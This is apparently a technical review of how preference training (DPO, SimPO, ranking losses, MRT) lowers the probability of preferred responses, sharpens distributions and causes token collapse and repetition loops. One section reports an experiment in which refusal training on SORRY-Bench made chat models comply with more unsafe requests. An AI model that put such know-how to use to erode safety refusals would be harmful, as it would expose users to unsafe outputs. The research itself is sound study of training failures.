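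In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed the inner product for Llama 3-8B on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several models answer the same prompts. It was positive in 71.4% of pairs, so lowering the probability of the rejected response usually pulls down that of the chosen one too. They then reduced the pressure on the rejected response by multiplying its implicit reward by a factor below 1. This made the chosen responses more probable than under ordinary DPO, but the model ranked slightly fewer held-out pairs correctly. The experiment is stronger evidence than the inner products alone because it changed the supposed cause and measured the effect.

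### Shared words after the difference

Two responses often differ at one point and then continue in the same words. Yuan and colleagues tested this case by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the correct label became more probable. With "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", the probability of the chosen response fell, and it fell further when both responses ended in "sentiment based on my judgement".

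The shared ending matters because training raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative", and both changes act on much the same parameters. If the model assigns a lower probability to the word after "Negative", the gradient there is larger, so the decrease outweighs the increase. Each shared word then slightly lowers the preferred response's probability, and with enough of them the total decrease exceeds the gain on the word that differs. Measurements of individual tokens fit this explanation. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical words were almost parallel.

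As expected, the overlap grew with the length of the shared ending. But the probability of the chosen response fell even though the overlap never reached the level at which the inequality predicts a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. Their inequality therefore describes the mechanism well but doesn't accurately predict the point at which displacement begins.

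### One prompt and one word

Razin and colleagues used pairs of answers with no words in common. Their prompts, taken from the Persona dataset, asked for a one-word answer on whether the model would say a given statement. For each pair of answers, they randomly chose ten prompts and did a separate run on each, with 100 steps of DPO after brief supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

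| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
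| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall did little harm because Llama moved from "Yes" to variants such as lower-case "yes", which a user would hardly notice. Severe failures occurred when the preferred and rejected responses had similar meanings. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" began to answer "Yes".

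To explain this, Razin and colleagues looked at the last step of the network. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, the unembedding $W_z$, and the token's score before the softmax is the inner product of $W_z$ and $h$. Training can change the scores by altering the unembeddings or by altering $h$. If it alters only the unembeddings, the chosen token can never become less probable, as Razin and colleagues prove for this one-word case. Changing $h$ is riskier because every token uses it. DPO moves $h$ along $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, and this alters the score of any token $z$ in proportion to

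$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

Suppose the vectors have only one coordinate, which measures how strongly a word denies something, with values of −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The direction from "Never" to "No" is 1 − 2 = −1. Moving one unit in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 2, lowers the score of "No" by 1 and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The loss improves because the score of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", but the score of "Yes" has risen relative to both.

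Real unembeddings have thousands of coordinates, but for every pair in the table, the larger part of $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$ was perpendicular to the chosen word's vector. Movement along $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$ therefore reflects how the two words differ more than what the chosen word means.

These results differ from those of the sentiment experiment, in which the probability GPT-2 assigned to a one-word answer rose. A theorem by Yuan and colleagues predicts such a rise, but it assumes frozen hidden embeddings. The two experiments differ in models, data and number of prompts, and it is unclear which difference reversed the outcome.

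### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position come into play. Razin and colleagues condensed their effect into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_k^{w},\; \sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|} h_k^{l} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_k^{w} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_k^w$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h_k^l$ is its counterpart for the rejected one. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed embeddings, minus the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. A higher score predicts a larger fall. The score has the same form as the condition from gradient entanglement, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. It takes much less compute because it needs only one pass of the data through the model and no gradients.

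CHES, which Razin and colleagues describe as a measure of similarity, gives two identical responses a score of zero, which is not the maximum. The score is positive only when the rejected response's embedding sum extends further in the direction of the chosen response's sum than the chosen sum does. Yang and colleagues found an identical pair in UltraFeedback in which both responses were "Female." Such a pair has no effect on DPO training because its two gradients cancel. The harmful pairs are similar but not identical, and in those with high scores the rejected response is often longer. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another, so extra tokens in the rejected response raise the score.

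The derivation makes two large simplifications. It treats hidden embeddings as free parameters that training can adjust directly, and it replaces a separate coefficient for each pair of positions with 1, because about 69% of those coefficients were positive. The score therefore needed an empirical test. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took five subsets of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained separate models on each. For Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the probability of the chosen responses fell. On the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen responses became more probable.

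Two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement: edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and the inner product of the final hidden embeddings alone. The edit distance result limits what the sentiment experiment can show. Shared wording can cause displacement when everything else is controlled, but in an ordinary dataset, how the model represents the two responses matters more than how many words they share.

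### Refusals that taught a model to comply

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between responses with the same label. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts. On those prompts, Llama's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on the remaining 15%.

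Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training then had to rank one refusal above another very similar one. The preferred refusals lost probability, and responses that complied with the request gained it. This happened even though the pairs were on-policy at the start, since each model had written its own.

In a comparison run that used responses from a varied set of other models, labeled by human raters, the preferred responses became more probable and the refusal rate did not drop. Discarding the pairs with high length-adjusted CHES scores also prevented the drop. These results make displacement a convincing explanation. However, refusal rates also fell when training used only pairs in which both responses complied. Displacement may not be the whole cause in that case, because such pairs contain no refusals to make less probable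 and directly reward one harmful answer over another.

### Other explanations

Earlier researchers attributed the fall to limited model capacity, which would prevent a model from satisfying many preferences at once. But displacement also occurred in the single-prompt experiments, where a model with eight billion parameters had only one preference to satisfy, so limited capacity is not necessary for it. More data can still make displacement worse. Razin and colleagues show that training on one prompt can lower the probability of another prompt's chosen token, most obviously when the first prompt's pair rejects that token, but sometimes even when the two pairs share no tokens. This could explain why Yang and colleagues also saw the average probability of chosen responses fall on held-out data.

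The probability of preferred responses can fall even without the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues found similar falls when they repeated the one-word experiments on base models. The squeezing effect, in which pushing one output down shifts its probability to the model's most likely output, also does not fully explain displacement. In the simple model that researchers used to derive the effect, the upward push on the chosen token always compensates for it.

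Im and colleagues attribute the fall to the missing partition function, an explanation that covers both DPO and SimPO. But the missing term does not itself lower the probabilities, so this explanation adds to the one based on overlap and does not replace it. In their illustration, responses A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and training on a preference for B over A lowers the probabilities of both A and B, so that of C rises. They assume the fall in B, citing Razin and colleagues, instead of deriving it from the missing term. When they added a penalty that keeps the pair's total probability steady, a method they call N-DPO, the chosen responses stayed close to their original probability. This result fits their explanation, but such a penalty should work whatever caused the fall.

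### Whether the fall does harm

A lower probability for the chosen response is not harmful if the probability moves to equally good answers. The chosen response is only one of many acceptable answers, and often another model wrote it. Razin and colleagues accept that this displacement may often be benign in general instruction training, given how well DPO has worked there. In mathematics, few answers are correct, so almost any displacement favours a wrong one. Several earlier papers had reported that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues add that a fall defeats the purpose of the training when the chosen response is meant to be imitated, as with a human demonstration or the output of a stronger system used to train a smaller one.

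The probability of a whole response is also a fragile measure, because a single token can lower it sharply. Im and colleagues compared the log-probability of each token before and after DPO for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest drops in each response clustered around 10. A drop of that size in one token is enough to make the entire response thousands of times less probable.

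From this, Im and colleagues conclude that a small set of outlier tokens accounts for most of the displacement. A chosen response could then lose nearly all its probability while the model's predictions still match it at almost every token, which helps explain how quality can improve despite this. They suspect that the outliers are mainly tokens to which the model already gave low probability, since such tokens dominate the gradient. If they are right, the drop matters even less, because the model seldom generated those tokens anyway.

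Their main evidence is the gap between the two distributions rather than a calculated share of the total fall. Chance alone would not produce −10, even as the lowest of several hundred values. If the changes followed a bell curve with 95% within 2.5 of zero, the lowest of 300 would usually be around −4.

The improvement in quality was uneven in this model. On AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 18.8% to 21.7%. The unadjusted win rate fell from 25.1% to 24.2%, and the average score on seven general benchmarks fell by 3.25 points. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved on both win rates but lost 2.8 points on the benchmarks. Outlier tokens may explain why displacement does so little visible damage, but these results don't rule out some damage.

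### What translation researchers measured

Translation has a close theoretical counterpart to displacement, in work on learning from logged feedback. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, wanted to improve a phrase-based system using a record of its past translations and users' reactions to them. Commercial services show only the translation they rate most probable, so the log contains one translation $y_t$ and one reward $\delta_t$ for each source sentence $x_t$. They considered a plain objective and a reweighted one, of the kind that Kreutzer and colleagues later used with rated translations. Both are to be maximized:

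$$V_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \delta_t\, \pi(y_t \mid x_t), \qquad V_{\text{reweighted}} = \frac{\sum_{t} \delta_t\, \pi(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

Both have degenerate solutions. A system can maximize the plain objective by giving every logged translation a probability of 1, including the bad ones, as long as their rewards are above zero. Reweighting removes that incentive, because raising a poor translation now lowers the average. But Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved that the reweighted objective reaches its maximum if one top-rated translation keeps any probability at all and every lower-rated one has none. An invented log of three translations, each of a different sentence, shows both problems:

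| | Start | Every translation at 1 | Almost everything lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation with reward 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Translation with reward 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Translation with reward 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Plain objective | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Reweighted objective | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

In the last column, the best translation has lost 98% of its probability and one nearly as good has lost all of its probability, yet the reweighted objective is at its maximum.

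The proof comes with a warning that the probability taken from a logged translation could go to worse ones, leaving a system worse than the one that produced the log. This is close to what Razin and colleagues named catastrophic displacement seven years later. However, the possibility was theoretical and concerned logged translations in general, not just preferred ones.

The remedy was to train a separate model to estimate the reward of any translation, so that the objective also covers unlogged translations that might gain probability. In simulations with BLEU as the reward, the German–English system started at 22.76 on TED talks. The reweighted objective added 0.67 points, and the best version with estimated rewards added 2.02. On French–English news, the gains were 0.94 and 1.13. The larger gains from estimated rewards are consistent with the degenerate solutions having been harmful, but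 estimated rewards also make the updates less noisy, which could have helped on its own.

Neither paper reports whether the logged translations, or the references, became more or less probable. The training program computed the model's probability for each logged translation, normalized over up to 1,000 candidates, but the published learning results are BLEU scores. The gains reported for MRT are in BLEU and human judgments, which do not measure these probabilities either. Choshen and colleagues examined token probabilities under REINFORCE, but their finding concerns words that were already likely, which may not be the words that deserve a high reward.

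Another paper on MRT or REINFORCE may contain the missing measurement. Without it, we can say only that some training objectives used in translation allowed likelihood displacement, not that it happened. Computing the probability of a set of reference translations under the same model before and after MRT would test this with little computation.

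## Why probability concentrates and text repeats

When training lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the lost probability moves to other outputs. It can spread over many outputs or concentrate on a few. Researchers use words such as "collapse" and "degeneration" for several different results.

A distribution becomes sharper when the most likely tokens at a position gain probability. Researchers measure sharpness by the probability of the top token or by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. A good translation model should be almost certain of many words, so sharpness is not a fault in itself.

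In a repetition loop, a phrase that has appeared twice becomes more likely to appear a third time, then a fourth, often until the text reaches its length limit. Loops depend on both the model's probabilities and the decoding method, which uses those probabilities to pick tokens. Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, studied a system that documents the code of financial software. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, 77% of 22 batch runs got stuck in loops. When they switched to beam search, which tracks several partial outputs at once, and stopped each search after five complete outputs, none of 20 runs got stuck.

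In generation collapse, one or a few tokens dominate at almost every position, whatever the prompt. Sharper distributions make loops more likely, because sampling from a very sharp distribution is close to greedy decoding. But a model can loop without any preference training, and it can collapse onto a token that ranked far below the most probable ones when training began.

### Sharpening in translation models

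Most of the tokens that REINFORCE samples and rewards were already likely, so their probability rises first, even if a less likely token would be better. Choshen and colleagues named this the peakiness effect and showed that it occurs even if the reward contains no information.

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and every token earns a reward of 1. The rewards favor no token, so the average update to the softmax scores is exactly zero. But training takes one sample at a time. The first token is sampled 70% of the time, and a step of size 1 then raises its probability to 0.80. Its probability falls to 0.38 if the second token is sampled, or 0.52 if the third is. The first token's average probability hardly changes, but most steps make the distribution sharper, and the average entropy drops from 0.75 to 0.69.

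Choshen and colleagues simulated this with a single softmax over 30,715 tokens, starting from the scores of a real translation model. One step with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. In a longer simulation, one target token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens with the highest initial scores earned 1, and all others earned 0. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps. The target became the most likely token only if it started in second place. When it started in third or fourth, it was still not the most likely after 100,000 steps.

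They then trained a full German–English system with BLEU as the reward. Average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. With a constant reward, which carries no information about which translations are good, BLEU still rose to 30.72. They suspected that sharpening had produced at least part of the gain.

It is unclear how sharpening would do that. If every distribution became sharper by the same factor, the top token would stay the same and greedy decoding would produce the same translation. In their system, somewhat more of the reference tokens ranked first after training, so the order at the top changed in places. They found little consistent movement among lower-ranked tokens.

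Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the test with a larger gap between the starting model and the task. They took a German–English model trained on data from a news translation task and adapted it to TED talks, with these results:

| Training signal | Relative rise in top-token probability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 115% | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 89% | 22.62 |
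| BLEU reward minus a running average | 95% | 24.53 |
| MRT with five samples | 104% | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on references | 25% | 29.38 |

Training with the constant reward sharpened the model most but left its BLEU score exactly equal to the starting model's at three beam sizes, with no variation over three runs. This suggests that no later checkpoint beat the starting one, and according to the accompanying text, scores deteriorated during training. A smaller learning rate improved the score by only 0.09. Likelihood training on the references gave the best translations with much less sharpening, so good translation in this domain did not require such a sharp model.

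These results refute sharpening as a general explanation for the gains from reinforcement learning, but they do not establish what happened in Choshen and colleagues' own experiment, where the model had already trained on the same kind of text. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's version of that setting, a constant reward raised BLEU from 34.12 to 34.13. But it raised the top-token probability by only 1%, so this run cannot show whether stronger sharpening would have helped. Even MRT, the best method there, reached 34.68, and such a small gain makes it hard to distinguish between explanations.

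The peakiness effect still holds despite the dispute, because every variant that Kiegeland and Kreutzer tried made the model sharper. But they also found that lower-ranked tokens can rise, and that sampling at a higher temperature, which selects unlikely tokens more often, moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks. MRT sharpened the distribution only slightly in Choshen and colleagues' simulations, which they attributed to its balanced updates within each sample, but in the full network it sharpened the distribution more than REINFORCE did. Parameters shared between contexts, which the simulations lacked, might explain the difference.

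These findings are only indirect evidence about repeated text, because both papers report token probabilities, token ranks and BLEU, and a model that concentrates probability on fewer tokens does not necessarily repeat itself.

### What happens when training pushes down an unlikely token

In the adaptation experiment, subtracting a running average from the reward, so that training also lowers the probability of bad translations, added about two BLEU points. Those translations were the model's own samples, so they were fairly likely. DPO often lowers the probability of responses that another model wrote, which the model in training might almost never produce. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) argue that this difference in likelihood matters a lot, and they call the result of lowering the probability of unlikely responses the squeezing effect.

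It follows from the gradient of the softmax. If a step of size $\eta$ pushes down token $y$, the scores change by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

Every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the leader gains most. Take the same three probabilities as before and a step of size 1:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
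|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Change in score from a push against C | +0.70 | +0.25 | −0.95 |
| Probability after a push against C | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Probability after a push against A | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The third row comes from multiplying each probability by $e$ to the power of its score change, which gives 1.41, 0.32 and 0.02, and dividing by their sum, 1.75. B lost probability even though nothing pushed against it and its score rose, because A's score rose more. C's probability was only 0.05 to begin with, so most of A's gain came from B. A push against A has a milder effect, and both other tokens gain probability.

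Ren and Sutherland prove two parts of this for a model whose hidden layers stay fixed. The punished token always loses probability, and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. They describe the rest as tendencies. The squeeze tends to be stronger when the distribution is already sharp and when the punished token is already unlikely. In a toy model with 50 classes, they punished a class with a probability of about 0.00001. The most likely class gained heavily, and even the classes close behind it lost probability.

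At the first token where the two responses differ, they still have the same context, so DPO's upward push on the chosen response cancels the squeeze. After that token their contexts differ, and this exact cancellation no longer applies. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar, but leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

Their experiments used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. During DPO they tracked the probability of many kinds of text: the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions, and random words. Late in training, all of these probabilities were falling. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's top token at every position in each chosen response, given the words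 so far. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. For a response of 100 tokens, that would mean a typical top-token probability rising from 0.32 to 0.53.

This is good evidence of sharpening, and the measure is close to the one translation researchers used. It is weaker evidence that the initially likely tokens gained probability, because the measure uses whichever token is most probable at each checkpoint and would also rise if a different token became the most probable.

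In a second experiment, Ren and Sutherland changed the supposed cause by fine-tuning a model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that DPO would push against likely text. The top-token measure ended lower than with the usual recipe, and other responses lost probability more slowly. After four epochs of DPO, this model's answers won 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. Before DPO, they had lost slightly more often than they won.

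Squeezing is a plausible cause of repetition, but this link has the least support. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a sharper model more easily produces repeated phrases. They show two examples of such text and say that it was less common with the modified recipe, but they give no counts. They also left degenerate responses out of the comparisons behind the win rates, so the win rates don't measure repetition.

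### A shift that the ranking loss barely registers

Squeezing should make likely tokens more likely, but Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found models collapsing onto tokens whose probability had been almost zero.

Most of their runs used a per-token ranking loss. For a pair, this is SimPO's loss without its target margin, and it compares average log-probabilities per token. For a list of four ranked responses, the model must score the best above the other three, the second above the remaining two, and the third above the last. The loss comes from preference ranking optimization, a 2024 method that differs from Hopkins and May's PRO despite sharing its initials. They trained on pairs from UltraFeedback and on 5,383 lists of responses about driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be.

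Llama-2-7B learned to rank the driving responses almost perfectly, putting the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 89% of the probability that other tokens lost had moved to a single token, "textt", and 96% of the model's samples were degenerate, nearly all of them repeating that token.

The same training made 14 of 17 base models collapse, some within the standard 504 training steps and others only after three or six times as many. Twelve collapsed onto one token. The other two, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash", words that fit the driving data. Li and colleagues count a run as collapsed once one token takes most of the released probability, even if the text still looks normal. In 11 of the 14 models, most samples had also failed. In the other three, repetition measures flagged at most 22% of samples. Two of the models that did not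 collapse, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B, trained for at most three times the standard number of steps, so Llama-3.2-3B is the only clear exception.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues compared the last hidden state of the trained model with that of the base model at every position. They split the change $\Delta h_t$ at position $t$ into an average and a remainder:

$$\Delta h_t = \bar b + r_t$$

The average $\bar b$, which they call the common-mode offset, was much the same across responses. Offsets computed separately for 900 responses had a median cosine similarity above 0.97 with their mean in each of six runs. The chosen and rejected responses also had similar offsets, with cosine similarities from 0.83 to 0.996.

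An invented example shows why a ranking loss does so little to prevent such a shift. Log-probabilities are in nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Suppose one token has nearly all the probability and a rare token lies 20 nats below it. Adding a certain vector to every hidden state then raises the rare token's score by 30 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The rare token ends up 10 nats above the token that was most likely before, and every other token's log-probability falls by about 10 nats. The average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall by about 10 nats, so the margin and the loss stay the same, even though the model now writes almost nothing except the rare token.

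The measured values come close to this. When Li and colleagues added the offset from a collapsed UltraFeedback run to the base model, the chosen score fell by 14.5 nats per token and the rejected score by 15.2. The loss depends on the 0.7 difference between these drops, not on the 14.5 that both scores lost. The MRT, PRO and DPO losses are all unchanged by a common shift, and here a particular vector inside the network produces that shift.

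Four interventions tested whether the offset causes the collapse:

- Li and colleagues added only the offset to the base model's hidden states, or only the remainder. The offset alone put the collapsing token on top at nearly every position in the rejected responses. The remainder alone rarely did.
- During training, they subtracted the offset before computing the scores of rejected responses, treating it as a constant. A growing offset could then no longer improve the loss by lowering those scores. In the main Llama-2 setting, most of the offset's length remained, but it no longer pointed toward any token, and the model did not collapse onto one.
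- They added the learned offset to an untrained base model, and the collapsing token took over on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. When they removed the part of the offset that favoured that one token, the model collapsed onto a different one.
- They removed half of the offset's effect on the token scores of the collapsed Llama-2 model while it was generating. The share of degenerate outputs on 60 prompts fell from 100% to 0%. Suppressing only the collapsing token left 22%, because the next token in the same direction took its place.

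The third test is the most convincing because it reproduces the failure without any preference training and has a proper control. The fourth succeeded only in a narrow sense, since the repaired model wrote normal text but did not produce the answer format, which it had never learned.

Fine-tuning without the ranking loss also creates an offset. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2 only on the chosen driving responses, the offset was more than half as long as in the collapsed run, but it raised no token's score by more than 3.4. The ranking loss therefore seems to redirect an existing offset toward particular tokens.

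A token can take over only if the offset raises its score by more than the initial gap between it and the leading token. Li and colleagues call the increase divided by this gap the dose. In 510 snapshots from ten collapsing models and three healthy runs, the collapsing token never led at a majority of positions while the median dose was below 1. A dose above 1 was not always enough. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose reached 2.75 for the ordinary token "e", but the text remained nearly as fluent as before.

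The tokens that took over had typically started 17 to 39 nats below the most likely token, which makes them at most one 24-millionth as likely. Squeezing cannot lift such a token, because it raises each token's score in proportion to its current probability. The squeezing account also treats hidden states as fixed, but here they moved. On the driving data, most of the tokens that took over were rare strings with unusually long output vectors, so the same offset raised their scores more. Rarity was not essential, though, since Llama-2 collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf" on UltraFeedback.

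Squeezing may still describe what ordinary DPO does. In Li and colleagues' DPO runs, 77% of the released probability went to the base model's ten most likely tokens, compared with 2% under the per-token ranking loss. That fits Ren and Sutherland's account, although those ten tokens already held most of the probability and would have gained from almost any redistribution.

### How far each loss keeps pushing

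Like the loss that caused the collapse, the DPO loss does not change when the log-probabilities of both responses shift by the same amount, so its stability needs an explanation. Li and colleagues propose one based on when a loss's gradient becomes negligible. A logistic loss multiplies each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the expression inside the $\sigma$ of the loss. This factor is 0.5 at $u = 0$ and falls to about 1% of that, 0.0067, at $u = 5$. Li and colleagues treat $u = 5$ as the practical stopping point. They call the gap between the two responses at that point, in nats per token, the loss's demand.

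For the per-token loss, $u$ is $\beta$ times the gap, so with $\beta = 0.12$ the gap must reach 5 / 0.12, or about 42 nats. SimPO subtracts its target margin $\gamma$, so the gap must reach $(5 + \gamma)/\beta$, which is 2.4 nats with $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. DPO sums over all the tokens, so $u$ is $\beta$ times the length times the gap, where the gap is measured relative to the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the average length of 182 tokens, the gap must reach 5 / 18.2, or about 0.3 nats.

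On UltraFeedback, the token "Conf" started a median of 17.5 nats below the leading token. The per-token loss keeps widening the gap between the two responses until it is more than twice that, while DPO practically stops long before. The table shows how several losses performed on the same pairs. The starting model is Llama-2-7B, except in the rows marked SFT, which start from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. The last column shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

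| Loss and training budget | Demand (nats) | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with reference model, 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained, 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO from SFT, 1× | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO from SFT, 3× | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
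| DPO, 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

DPO's reference model does not explain its stability, since adding a reference model to the per-token loss changed almost nothing. DPO did develop an offset, which tripled in length between the two budgets, but the offset pointed only weakly toward any token.

Low demand fits these results but cannot be the whole explanation. SimPO's demand is far below 17.5 nats, yet it collapsed when Li and colleagues trained all the parameters for three times as long. Demand limits the gap between two responses but not how far the probabilities of both can fall. Conversely, Li and colleagues lowered DPO's $\beta$ as far as 0.0003, which raises its demand to about 92 nats by the same formula, and the dose still did not pass 1. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that when responses differ in length, an equal fall per token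 cancels in SimPO, which compares averages, but not in DPO, which compares sums.

Translation offers another check on the formula, though this calculation is new and unpublished. With MRT's usual $\alpha$ of 0.005 in place of $\beta$ and two candidates of 30 tokens each, the demand would be 5 / (0.005 × 30), or about 33 nats. That is close to the value at which Llama-2 collapsed, but MRT improved translations substantially. One difference is that the pairs in Li and colleagues' runs were fixed, while MRT keeps drawing new samples, which would expose a junk token much as PRO's refreshed candidates do.

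SimPO also failed by producing strings of unrelated words, without loops or a dominant token. At the standard budget, the released probability spread thinly over the vocabulary. Repetition measures flagged under 1% of the samples, although the reward model scored the base model's answers higher more than 90% of the time. Adding SimPO's offset to the base model did not reproduce this failure, so it must have a different cause. The failure was much milder when SimPO was applied after supervised fine-tuning, as developers normally do, but longer training still made the answers worse.

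Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs did not reveal any of these problems. Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, the runs that ranked responses best tended to produce the worst text, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and win rate. The runs use different losses, so this doesn't mean that better ranking itself makes text worse, but it does make ranking accuracy a poor basis for choosing between them. The offset was more informative. In seven of nine models, the token that eventually dominated was already among the eight that the offset favoured most, up to 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues found this only by re-examining finished runs.

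Combining the subtraction from the second intervention with a penalty on the offset's length or its effect on token scores prevented collapse in four base models at up to three times the standard budget. A likelihood term on the chosen response was not enough by itself. At six times the standard budget, the penalties worked less well on two OLMo models, where probability moved to punctuation, early endings or groups of related words. Also penalizing the position-specific remainder solved this for OLMo-3 but not OLMo-2.

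### Using DPO to stop loops

Two groups have used DPO to remove repetition, with looping text as the rejected response. This suggests that preference training does not simply cause it.

In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to transcribe scanned documents in Brazilian Portuguese. Such models sometimes loop, repeating a passage until they reach the token limit, which also slows every other request on the same server. The team collected transcriptions from four fine-tuned models, had a larger model score them, and built 49,170 preference pairs. Wherever possible, they kept looping outputs as rejected examples. The table gives the share of 496 test pages on which each model looped.

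| Starting model | Untuned | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

DPO reduced looping in all five models. Most of the rates represent only a few pages, since 1.61% is eight pages and 0.20% is one, but Gemma's fall from 80 pages to 20 is much harder to attribute to chance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B still looped more often than before any training, and DPO also lowered its transcription score from 0.819 to 0.793. Cardoso and colleagues did not run DPO on pairs without looping examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those examples from the effect of further training on better transcriptions.

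Wang and colleagues created rejected responses by repeating part of a correct output 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, for three tasks on which their model tended to loop. Looping fell from between 13% and 30% to zero on the first task, from 60% to 2% on the second and from 45% to zero on the third. The test sets had only 25 to 30 cases, so the 2% is less than one case and can't be a simple count from one run. Training on examples with only two repetitions left 5% to 8% of cases looping, and eight or sixteen repetitions worked better.

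These successes are compatible with both mechanisms. A model that tends to loop gives the next repetition a high probability, so DPO is lowering the probability of a likely token. As in the last row of the squeezing example, the probability then moves to the other plausible options, which usually include continuing correctly. The pairs are often favourable too. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model has to list each method call once, and the two responses are identical until the chosen one moves on to the next call and the rejected one repeats the previous call. DPO raises one token and lowers the other in the same context, where no squeeze occurs.

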